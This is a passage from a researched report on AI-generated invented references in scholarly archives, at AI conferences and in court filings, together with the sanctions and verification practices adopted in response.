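| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August total, despite its low rate, because it is so large. The monthly number is evidently scaled up from the sample. SSRN's count of 767 at a rate of 1.91% implies only about 40,000 references for the month, roughly a tenth of its monthly average if its data cover the same years as arXiv's. SSRN probably has the highest rate, but the exact figure may be based on little data.

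The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people only then began using AI to find sources as well as polish text, because chatbots had gained search functions and research agents had appeared. Search usually makes a model less likely to invent a reference, so if this explanation is right, the number of references people take from AI must have grown faster than the error rate fell.

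The estimate assumes that the normal error rate has stayed at its pre-2023 level, so it would be too high if authors had started to cite more works that indexes miss. Two findings make that unlikely to explain the whole rise. Across arXiv subfields, the rate of invented references was higher where abstracts had more linguistic marks of AI writing (r = 0.441), and the same was true of individual papers. But the correlation is moderate, and computer scientists, who use AI heavily, also cite many technical reports and web pages.

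Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The software compared only titles, so a corrupted reference with a real title and false authors counts as genuine. An invented work that several papers cite also counts as genuine because of the rule for Google Scholar. Coverage is poor for niche venues, heavily mathematical papers and fields where references usually omit titles. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, which seems right for false references overall but is less certain for entirely invented ones.

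### Who writes them and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues found that most invented references are spread thinly across many papers, not concentrated in a few that a chatbot wrote from start to finish. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN was a partial exception because its heavily affected group rose by 2 points, but its lightly affected group still grew more, by 7.4 points. A typical affected paper therefore has mostly real references, with one or two false ones among them.

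Papers with invented references tend to come from less experienced researchers. Zhao and colleagues compared these papers with others from the same field and time, and counted what each paper's last author, often the senior member of the team, had published by 2022. On arXiv and bioRxiv, last authors on papers with invented references had published about 62% less than those on the comparison papers. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had much higher rates of invented references than large teams. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, and a small team has fewer people who might notice.

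By 2025, the less experienced authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that AI has enabled careless or inexperienced researchers to produce many more papers. That may be true, but part of the increase would happen without AI as researchers progress in their careers. A researcher who started in 2022 has almost no publications from before 2023 and may have several in 2025.

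Invented references also credit real people. The names in them are 22.2% less likely than those in real references to belong to anyone with a publication record. When a name matches a real researcher, that researcher has on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the people credited in comparable real references. Male names are also 6.4 percentage points more common, although Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. One would expect these patterns from a model that completes a reference with the names that appear most often with the topic in its training data.

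The real references in affected papers also lean towards prominent authors. If AI suggested many of them, its effect on who gets cited could be larger than the invented references alone would imply, because there are far more real ones. Alternatively, newcomers may simply cite prominent authors more.

### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv has volunteer moderators who, with the help of automated screening, decide whether a submission is suitable. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all invented references submitted to arXiv got through, because the moderators accept far more papers than they reject. The moderators were not systematically checking reference lists at the time. They rejected manuscripts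 for other faults and removed some invented references along with them. The figure therefore describes arXiv before the penalties of 2026, and a deliberate check should do better.

Journals have more time and more people to check each paper than preprint servers do. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing. The comparison leaves out preprints that no journal accepted, so it misses cases in which an editor rejected the whole paper. Some unmatched references are also real works that nobody had any reason to delete, which could inflate the percentage. But even a considerably lower figure would mean that publication in a journal offers little assurance that the cited works exist.

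A journal's prestige is also a weak guide to how many of its references are invented. The rate was markedly higher in the tenth of biomedical journals with the lowest impact and markedly lower in the top tenth, but among the rest it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### How invented works enter scholarly indexes

Google Scholar builds some entries from the reference lists of other papers, without finding the full text of the cited work. If a published paper cites an invented article, that article can get an entry. An author who later searches for the title finds the entry, takes it as confirmation that the article exists and copies the reference. The second citation makes the entry look more credible to the next person who searches.

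Zhao and colleagues found that entries of this kind, which match no real publication but which other papers already cite, have increased steeply since 2024 in all four archives. An entry in Google Scholar is therefore weaker evidence that a paper exists than it used to be, and a careful reader should look for the abstract or full text on the site of a publisher or archive.

Zhao and colleagues also warn of a second loop, in which developers train new models on papers with invented references and the models learn to repeat them. There is little sign of this so far. In the biomedical comparison, models mostly made up new false references, so copying by people seems the more immediate problem.

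### Counts from AI conferences

Zhao and colleagues could only estimate totals. Two other teams looked for individual cases at AI conferences and had people confirm each one.

The 295 papers in which Sakai and colleagues confirmed a false reference come from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences and their workshops. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 (20 papers) to 2.59% in 2025 (275 papers). EMNLP 2025, the last conference in the sample, had 154 of them, or 3.7% of its papers. At the earlier 2025 conferences, about half of the affected papers came from workshops, where standards are usually lower. At EMNLP, 105 of the 154 were in the main conference or in Findings, its companion volume for other accepted papers.

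These numbers are lower bounds, because Sakai and colleagues concentrated on references that mention arXiv or an ACL venue and stopped checking a paper after confirming one false reference. If each of the 154 papers had only one, false references would make up 0.09% of the 177,818 at EMNLP, less than a quarter of the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. The two results are compatible because Sakai and colleagues left so much of each reference list unchecked.

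GPTZero's list of 100 false references comes from a scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The table by Shmatko and colleagues has 51 different titles, or 1.1% of the papers scanned. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in their introduction but 53 in the table's heading, so later reports differ. One paper contains 13 of the 100 references, but 47 of the 51 have only one or two on the list, much as one would expect from the audit of the archives.

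GPTZero had earlier reported 50 false references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference. Its NeurIPS report does not give the number of ICLR papers scanned, so readers cannot turn the ICLR count into a rate. GPTZero has an interest in the problem looking large, because it sells the tool that produced both counts, advertises it to authors and conference organisers in the NeurIPS report, and was working with ICLR on future submissions. However, anyone can check the 100 NeurIPS cases it published. Its claim to have found "hundreds" there is harder to verify.

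ACL has since produced a larger count of its own, finding that more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference cited works that do not exist. Reviewers had caught many other such papers earlier. The problem seems to be rarer outside AI. In the analysis that Retraction Watch reported, one in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 (0.36%) had fabricated references.

### The rules in 2026

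Until 2026, most rules on AI and references only made authors responsible, in general terms, for everything in their papers. NeurIPS told authors in 2025 not to include "citations of non-existent material", but its reviewers missed the cases that GPTZero found. In 2026, several organisations added specific penalties or began enforcing existing ones.

| Organisation | What breaks the rule | Consequence | Known enforcement |
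|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Incontrovertible evidence that authors did not check a model's output | One-year ban, then possible restrictions | No figures released with the policy |
| ACL 2026 | Citing works that do not exist | Rejection, even after acceptance | More than 100 accepted papers |
| ICLR 2026 | A confirmed false reference | Rejection, with a right of appeal | Part of 779 rejections for all violations |
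| NeurIPS 2026 | Hallucinated citations, as a breach of the Code of Conduct | No fixed penalty stated beside the rule | No figures released with the policy |

arXiv's penalty received the most attention. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced it in May, and The Next Web called it the first formal penalty of its kind at a major preprint platform. The announcement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, reasons that if authors plainly did not check what a model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Invented references are one example of such evidence. Another is a comment from the model that the authors forgot to delete. After the year is over, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them.

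Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", typically until the author has submitted three such papers. Software identifies suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but only if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it would let the collaboration impose the main sanction and might suspend only the submitter. Sigurðsson described all this as enforcing existing policy.

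Research integrity experts welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. The audit's figure for August 2025 was 3,353 invented references. If each affected paper had three, arXiv would have had about 1,100 papers to deal with that month. A person has to confirm each case, and the requirement of incontrovertible evidence slows this down. The ban may still deter authors even if few are caught, since being barred from submitting to arXiv for a year is serious in computer science or physics.

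ICLR has described its procedure in the most detail. ICLR (2026) reports that its software had "a significant false positive rate", for instance on translated titles. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, therefore checked the flags first, and the programme chairs rechecked them all. At least three people looked at every flagged paper. ICLR rejected papers with a confirmed false reference, which included real works cited with grossly wrong details, and let authors appeal. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds and does not state how many of these had false references. ICLR can also reject the submissions of a reviewer who cites invented works in a very poor review.

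For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on how the authors used AI. A "substantial falsehood" from a language model "might lead to desk rejection" (rejection without full review). That sentence does not mention invented references, so the programme chairs will have to decide whether one counts as a substantial falsehood.

ACL's chairs ran their software on the final versions of accepted papers, when anonymity no longer mattered, and had senior members of the committee confirm each flag. They then rejected the papers with confirmed flags, whether a person or a model had made up the reference, although some authors had probably already arranged their travel. The authors have to resubmit through the normal process.

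The NeurIPS handbook (2026) states that hallucinated citations violate its Code of Conduct. It lists severe penalties, including withdrawing a published paper and notifying the author's institution, but under the separate Code of Ethics. An author therefore cannot easily tell what penalty a single invented reference would bring.

A fourth conference, ICML, rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of its submissions. It did so because 398 reviewers connected with those papers had broken its rules on using language models to write reviews (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*), so the figure does not measure how many submissions had invented references.

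Journal publishers have to consider published papers as well as submissions, and a correction may be enough if a paper's conclusions stand. PLOS requires intent for a finding of misconduct, which is a much stricter test than the one at ACL or ICLR, where the decision depends on whether the reference exists.

### What an invented reference proves

After GPTZero published its list, the NeurIPS board responded that even if 1.1% of the papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, authors might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it for a formatted reference.

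The board is right that a proof does not become wrong because an article in its bibliography does not exist. The innocent explanation is less convincing for most cases. Rao and Callison-Burch found that models given a real title and first author seldom substitute a different paper, whereas Ansari classified most of GPTZero's references as total fabrications. But a vaguer request could produce worse results, and the NeurIPS team that corrected its reference did have a real paper in mind. A reader therefore cannot tell from appearance alone whether a reference is badly garbled or never had a source.

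The fullest reply to the board came from Jessica (2026), who signed only her first name to *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University. She argues that a reference is evidence and that conferences should treat an invented one like an invented experimental result. She limits this to references so distorted that an ordinary reader could not find the intended work. She also grants that accidents happen, and describes a friend who gave a model a complete, correct reference list just before a deadline and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper that listed the friend as an author alongside famous researchers.

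Jessica does not think the accident excuses the authors, because they left no time to check the output of a tool known to make such errors. Machine learning researchers can hardly claim not to know this, so the most likely explanation is that accuracy was not a priority. She cares little whether NeurIPS lets the 2025 authors correct their papers, but she objects to a tolerant statement because it encourages others to take the same risk.

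Comparing invented references to invented experiments goes too far in many cases. One of her readers pointed out that authors often cite works as a formality, for instance to establish that a disease is a burden on society, and suggested judging an invented reference by the kind of statement it supports. This helps when deciding whether to rely on a paper. The main result may be unaffected if the false reference supports a background remark, but part of the argument has no support if the reference is the source of a method, dataset or number used in the analysis.

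Her inference about carelessness is stronger and has some evidence behind it. The higher rate of invented references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected suggests that they tend to accompany other faults. But more than 100 of the affected ACL papers had satisfied their reviewers in other respects. To settle the dispute, someone would need to compare the experiments or proofs in affected papers with those in other papers, which none of the counts in this section does. Until then, an invented reference is a good reason to examine the rest of a paper closely, but not to assume that its results are false.

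Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties for authors and would rather give them a checking tool to use before submission. The growing number of invented works in Google Scholar makes it more plausible that an author copied a false entry in good faith. Such an author didn't make up the source, but still cited a work without opening it. Strict penalties would also fall mainly on inexperienced researchers in small teams, for whom a year without arXiv could do lasting damage. Rejection with a chance to resubmit, as at ACL, seems a reasonable response to a first offence. It delays publication by several months and makes the authors check their references.

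### Spinellis's proposal

In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (August 2026), Spinellis suggested changing how authors produce references. Registration agencies issue DOIs and keep a record of each work that has one. Under his scheme, every paper would contain the records of the works it cites in machine-readable form, and each reference with a DOI would carry it as a tag in the PDF. A conference could then compare the data in the paper with the agency's copy. Since a model might retrieve a correct record and still print a false reference, software would also measure how closely the printed text resembles the record. A person would still have to check references without a DOI, but the organisers would know in advance how many there were.

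This would remove much of the parsing and fuzzy matching that cause false flags today. There is also some evidence that leaving references to ordinary code works. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports from a test of 100 references that tools which retrieve real papers and verify citations by code almost never invent references. These tools still make small errors in citation details and cite real papers for claims the papers don't support.

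Spinellis doubts that better reference checks are worth much. He thinks most papers have far more references than they need to provide evidence, give credit and establish what is new. Long lists used to show that an author had studied the literature, and they added to the citation counts that institutions use to judge researchers. Now that a chatbot can produce such a list in seconds, the list no longer shows that the author studied anything, and verifying it would only make a pointless practice more accurate. He quotes a colleague who called hallucinated references "very much typos", which he takes as a sign that many citations matter little to the people who write them.

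He therefore wants conferences and journals to stop expecting long reference lists and to drop the extra pages that some allow for them. Instead of writing the usual survey of related work, authors would archive an AI-assisted literature search, with its queries, the papers it retrieved and the analysis. His example of good science without references is Einstein, whose paper on special relativity has none and whose paper on general relativity has three, in footnotes.

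A shorter list would be easier to check and would keep the references that matter. The example of Einstein is less persuasive, because few specialists today can assume, as a physicist in 1905 could, that readers know most of the relevant work. The archived search would need checking too, since its record could be complete even if the model had missed or misread an important paper. Fewer references would also remove one of the easiest warnings for a reader to check. An author who pastes in a chatbot's output unread will probably be just as careless with the numbers and conclusions, where mistakes are much harder to find.

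## Invented cases in court filings and what courts require

Invented references tend to do more harm in court than in science. Lawyers in the United States and England argue largely from earlier decisions, so an argument that relies on a nonexistent case loses part of its support, whereas a paper can often survive the loss of a background citation. Opposing lawyers also have a reason to look up every case in a filing, and most papers never get that kind of scrutiny.

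The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. When the airline asked the judge to dismiss the claim, the claimant's two lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, used ChatGPT to prepare their reply. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that at least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and produced what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

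On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, largely because they avoided finding out the truth and misled the court after the cases were first questioned. American courts still quote his statement that a fake opinion is not existing law. Some six weeks before the *Mata* ruling, an appeal court in Western Australia had already found that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities.

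### Charlotin's database

By 10 October 2026, Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had listed 2,184 decisions. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list two days later and found that 1,492 of the decisions (68%) came from the United States and the other 692 from dozens of countries. The US share is probably high partly because many US decisions are online and the legal press follows them closely. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

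Most of the US entries (885) concern people who represented themselves, while 587 concern lawyers. Entries for lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, but he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, and says this is a judgement call. The hallucinated content is usually a fake citation. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, in which 53% were invented cases and nearly all the rest misdescribed or misquoted real cases.

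The rule leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed, that a lawyer withdrew before the judge took them up, or that a judge addressed only briefly. Charlotin says the database does not track all fake citations. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

Some entries record only a warning or an order to explain, not a punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries for US lawyers and a sum of money in 158, with a median of $3,000. The sums include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees.

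### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) studied 114 US cases from the database that involved lawyers and dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. She read the court orders, and where necessary the dockets, to find out which side had filed the errors and which firm the lawyer worked for. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices, 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms of more than 1,000. The lawyers acted for the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and for the defendant in 31%.

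These figures describe the lawyers in the database and do not show that a solo practitioner is more likely than others to cite an invented case. To show that, Pfefferkorn would have needed to know what share of all filings comes from small firms. That share is probably large, since she says small firms dominate the profession. There are still good reasons to expect a real difference. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a brief, and the main commercial databases are expensive.

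Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. In Vaquill's larger set, 117 entries named a tool. About 57 mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold specifically to lawyers. A firm that bans ChatGPT but trusts its legal software would still risk filing invented cases.

Some lawyers repeat the mistake. Five appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and one family lawyer appeared in four within 30 days.

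### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

The most severe outcome so far for a client came in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York trademark dispute in which one lawyer filed false citations three times. Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes what happened in unusual detail.

In June 2025, Steven Feldman asked the court to dismiss the claims against his client Affable Avenue, one of many defendants. Two days later, Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, sent him a list of errors in his brief. At least 13 of the cases it cited did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words he had quoted. MacMull gave him a deadline to tell the court. Feldman replied that he had lost access to a legal database and could not verify some citations. He then asked MacMull to check his new draft and falsely claimed that he had already told the court. MacMull reported the errors himself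 on 26 June.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. He responded a day late and contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*, using a quotation that does not appear in *Mata*. Failla searched for the words on Google and found them in a law firm's article about the case.

In August, while waiting for a hearing, Feldman submitted another brief. It cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast", with a volume and page number that belong to an unrelated criminal appeal. He meant a different *Himmelstein*, a decision by New York's highest court on the consumer law in dispute. Both sides, including Feldman himself, had already cited that decision correctly.

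Feldman testified at the hearing that he had found cases for the first brief through Google and vLex, a research service with some AI functions, and had no time to go to a law library. He then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, using vLex, Paxton AI and an AI program once more. He had not checked the citations himself. He suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors, but Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had generated the false citations. She said that a quarter of his cases did not exist, and he replied that it was 14 out of 60.

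On 5 February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's papers and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits of its defence. The court will set the damages later. Failla had considered milder penalties, but Feldman had continued to file false citations after explicit warnings. He had either known that his method would produce them or avoided finding out, which was enough to establish bad faith. Under US law, a client generally bears the consequences of its lawyer's conduct.

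MacMull then asked for $43,086.59 for his work on the matter. On 9 October 2026, Failla ordered Feldman to pay him $38,877.59 (National Law Review, 2026). She cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practises alone and has limited means. At MacMull's rate of $575 an hour, the fees he requested work out to about 73 hours, including time spent on the fee request. Feldman objected that the work had been unnecessary, but Failla rejected this because courts depend on lawyers to report their opponents' false citations.

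Such awards may encourage lawyers to check each other's filings, as the National Law Review suggests, but MacMull waited more than 15 months for his and had no guarantee of getting anything. Failla's reasoning is also little help when neither side has a lawyer.

### The appeals from Athens, Tennessee

Five weeks after the default judgment, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, punished two lawyers over citations in three related appeals. The appeals arose from lawsuits about an incident at a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. The city's lawyers suggested in a footnote to one brief that their opponents' citations were not genuine. The judges found over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact across the appeals, not counting typing errors or sloppy references, Judge John K. Bush writes in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (2026).

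The court asked the lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. It also asked for a copy of every authority, with the quoted passages highlighted. They provided none of this, replying instead that the order was void because no judge had signed it, and accused the court of harassment.

The court fined each of them $15,000, ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for all three appeals and double its costs, and referred them to the chief judge for possible discipline. Press accounts differ on the fine. Mondaq reports $45,000 for each lawyer and a total of $116,315.09, apparently because its author multiplied $15,000 by three appeals. But Bush gives the three appeals as one reason for choosing $15,000, so that amount already covers them. Mondaq lists $26,315.09 in fees and no costs. With two $15,000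 fines, the total would be $56,315.09.

The Sixth Circuit never expressly found that AI had produced the fake citations, as LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out, and the penalty did not depend on such a finding. Bush adopts a California court's rule that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source.

In a footnote, the court repeats a remark from two earlier decisions that AI is more likely to hallucinate when there are "little to no existing authorities" for what the user wants, for instance when a lawyer asks for a case to back a principle that has no support. An invented case could then be a sign that the argument has no basis. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation that models guess when they have no clear answer, but the courts offer no measurements.

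A legal point can have real support even when the case cited for it is invented, and both disputes include examples. One of the Athens briefs cited a "Jones v. Hamilton County" on how appeal courts review certain sanctions. No such case appears at the cited page, but a real decision with that name supports the point. Feldman's false *Himmelstein* also took the place of a real case. Bush declined to infer that the Athens appeals had been hopeless from the start, because some genuine case law might have supported them. A lawyer who discovers an invented case should therefore search again for support for the legal point and drop it only if the search finds nothing.

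### How to check a case

The first step is to find the decision in an official or established source, such as a court's website or Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. A US citation like "908 F.3d 49" gives a volume, a series of published decisions and a page, so anyone with access can look it up. The name, court, date and page must all belong to the same decision, because a matching name alone is weak evidence. After MacMull reported the false *Himmelstein*, Feldman sent Failla a search result for a real case called "Himmelstein v. Comcast", but that case had a different citation and concerned credit reports.

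Unpublished decisions take longer to check because they may have only a database number. When the Sixth Circuit could not find "Berg v. Knox County", it tried the Westlaw number, searched its own archive and looked for other documents that cited the case, but found only the brief it was reviewing. Three real decisions had the same name, but none dealt with the legal question at issue.

The lawyer then has to read the case. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that the authorities exist and are valid. Feldman usually looked for later cases that cited the one he wanted. Failla accepted this as a useful addition to reading the case, but it shows only what another court thought the case had decided.

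While reading, the lawyer confirms that the court decided what the brief says it decided and that every quotation appears word for word. The Athens lawyers attributed three quotations to a Supreme Court decision that contains none of them. They also cited *Jones* for the claim that people without lawyers are exempt from a certain sanction, although the court in *Jones* upheld that sanction.

Finally, the case must still be good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has overturned the relevant part. Commercial databases include citators, which list later decisions and flag negative ones. A lawyer without a subscription can often use a law library, as Feldman admitted he could have done. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends the free tools of her organisation, the Free Law Project, for comparing AI output with court records.

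Lawyers can use the Sixth Circuit's questions to Irion and Egli as a good routine before filing. A lawyer who has already saved a copy of every authority and highlighted the quoted passages can respond within hours to a court order asking those questions. Another round of AI review does not replace these steps.

If a false citation gets through anyway, the lawyer should tell the court and the other side at once and explain where it came from, as the federal appeals court in California instructed in *Lnu v. Blanche*. Removing the case quietly is risky. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported, and the judge called it a cover-up. Vaquill's review of several orders shows how courts treated lawyers who were less than open:

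| Case | Penalty | Conduct after the error |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve | Did not alert the court and blamed an intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | $110,204.38 | Deleted the cases but kept the legal claims |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming, in the court's view |
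| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court | Filed a correction that did not disclose AI use or apologise |

In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the court wrote that openness would or might have led to a lighter penalty. The sums are hard to compare because the cases differ in the number of false citations and in how much work those citations caused.

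### What rules and guidance add

The duty to check legal filings predates ChatGPT. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable case for changing it. A New York federal judge who acts on her own initiative must find bad faith before punishing a breach, which is one reason Failla examined Feldman's explanations so closely. On appeal, a separate rule allows courts to award fees and up to double costs even for a careless filing. But the Sixth Circuit had to rely on its inherent powers to impose the fines, and using those powers requires a finding of bad faith or something close to it.

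The American Bar Association applied these duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, and told managers at law firms to set clear policies on its use. The amount of checking the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task, so each firm has to decide how much is enough. Courts have been less flexible about citations. In *United States v. Farris*, where a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product from the owner of Westlaw, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

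Some courts also want an explicit statement. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change in one southern state that requires filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu* but did not adopt a general one.

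Pfefferkorn would like every US court to require lawyers to declare that they understand AI tools can make mistakes, and she would like state bars to provide compulsory training. She concedes that some lawyers would sign the declaration and still file invented cases. A declaration adds little to a lawyer's legal duty, because the lawyer's signature already certifies the filing. It may do more for people who represent themselves, since it could be the first warning they get.

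In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. Lawyers who fail to do so may have to answer to a professional regulator. Charlotin lists an immigration case from November 2025 in which the Upper Tribunal referred a lawyer for discipline over one invented case and four misdescribed ones.

A year later, a similar case involved the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. A senior prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search. If so, a policy that covers only chatbots would not have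 prevented the error. Most of the year's other British cases, the Guardian reported, involved people without lawyers, often in employment tribunals, and professional discipline does not apply to them.

### Court orders with invented content

Judges and their staff use AI too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's temporary order against the state's limits on teaching about diversity. The order cited an appeal decision that does not exist, misidentified parties, quoted made-up legislative text and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool but called the errors "clerical". On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit set aside the preliminary injunction in the case and ordered the case transferred to another judge. In Oklahoma, a state judge admitted to an investigator that he had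 used ChatGPT for research and had issued an order with two invented citations.

Errors like these are more dangerous in a court order than in a lawyer's filing, because an order binds the parties and other people treat it as a source of law. Finding the order in an official database confirms that it is real, but not that the cases it cites are. Someone who relies on the order without opening those cases may repeat the invented citations, much as scientists copy invented references from Google Scholar. In *Judges On AI*, William Matthewman (2026), himself a judge, advises courts to vet how their staff use AI.

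### Whether sanctions deter

Bush justified the $15,000 fines partly by saying that smaller ones "have plainly been inadequate", and pointed to the continuous stream of new cases. Those cases show that fines have not stopped the practice, but not how many more there would have been without fines, and two other things have changed in the meantime.

The number of invented cases could rise even if each AI user became more careful, because more people are using AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates, who are mostly law students working at firms for a few months, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

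The other possible explanation is better detection. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it, which is that better detection should also have uncovered more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair objection to the idea that Charlotin has become better at finding decisions, but not to the idea that judges and opposing lawyers have become better at spotting invented cases. If nobody questioned an invented case in 2023, no court wrote a decision about it for Charlotin to find.

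The total in the database has risen at an uneven pace:

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace nearly doubled and then stayed level through most of 2026, while AI use was probably still growing. Lawyers and litigants could be starting to check more. But the table counts cases by when Charlotin added them, not when courts decided them, and he may be near the limit of what he can process. Judges may also have stopped writing at length about a familiar problem.

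Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a somewhat better test of whether penalties deter. Fines and suspensions threaten a lawyer's livelihood, so if they worked well, entries for lawyers should have grown more slowly than entries for people without lawyers. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn found 114 US cases with lawyers and 160 with people who represented themselves. A year later, Vaquill counted 587 and 885. Both groups had grown more than fivefold, and the lawyers' share had fallen only from 42% to 40%. This gives little sign of a strong deterrent effect, though the comparison is rough, because the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds and courts also penalise people without lawyers.

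Small penalties may be part of the reason. Most entries for US lawyers record no payment, and a lawyer who expects to save hours on every brief may accept a small risk of losing $3,000. Judges have recently imposed harsher penalties. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports. But even heavy penalties don't deter every lawyer. Feldman kept filing false citations after the court had warned him, and both Athens lawyers already had disciplinary records for misleading courts.

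To find out whether sanctions work, researchers would have to draw random samples of filings from successive years and look up every case they cite. This would show how often invented cases appear, including those that no judge or opponent noticed.

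## Checking that a real source supports the claim

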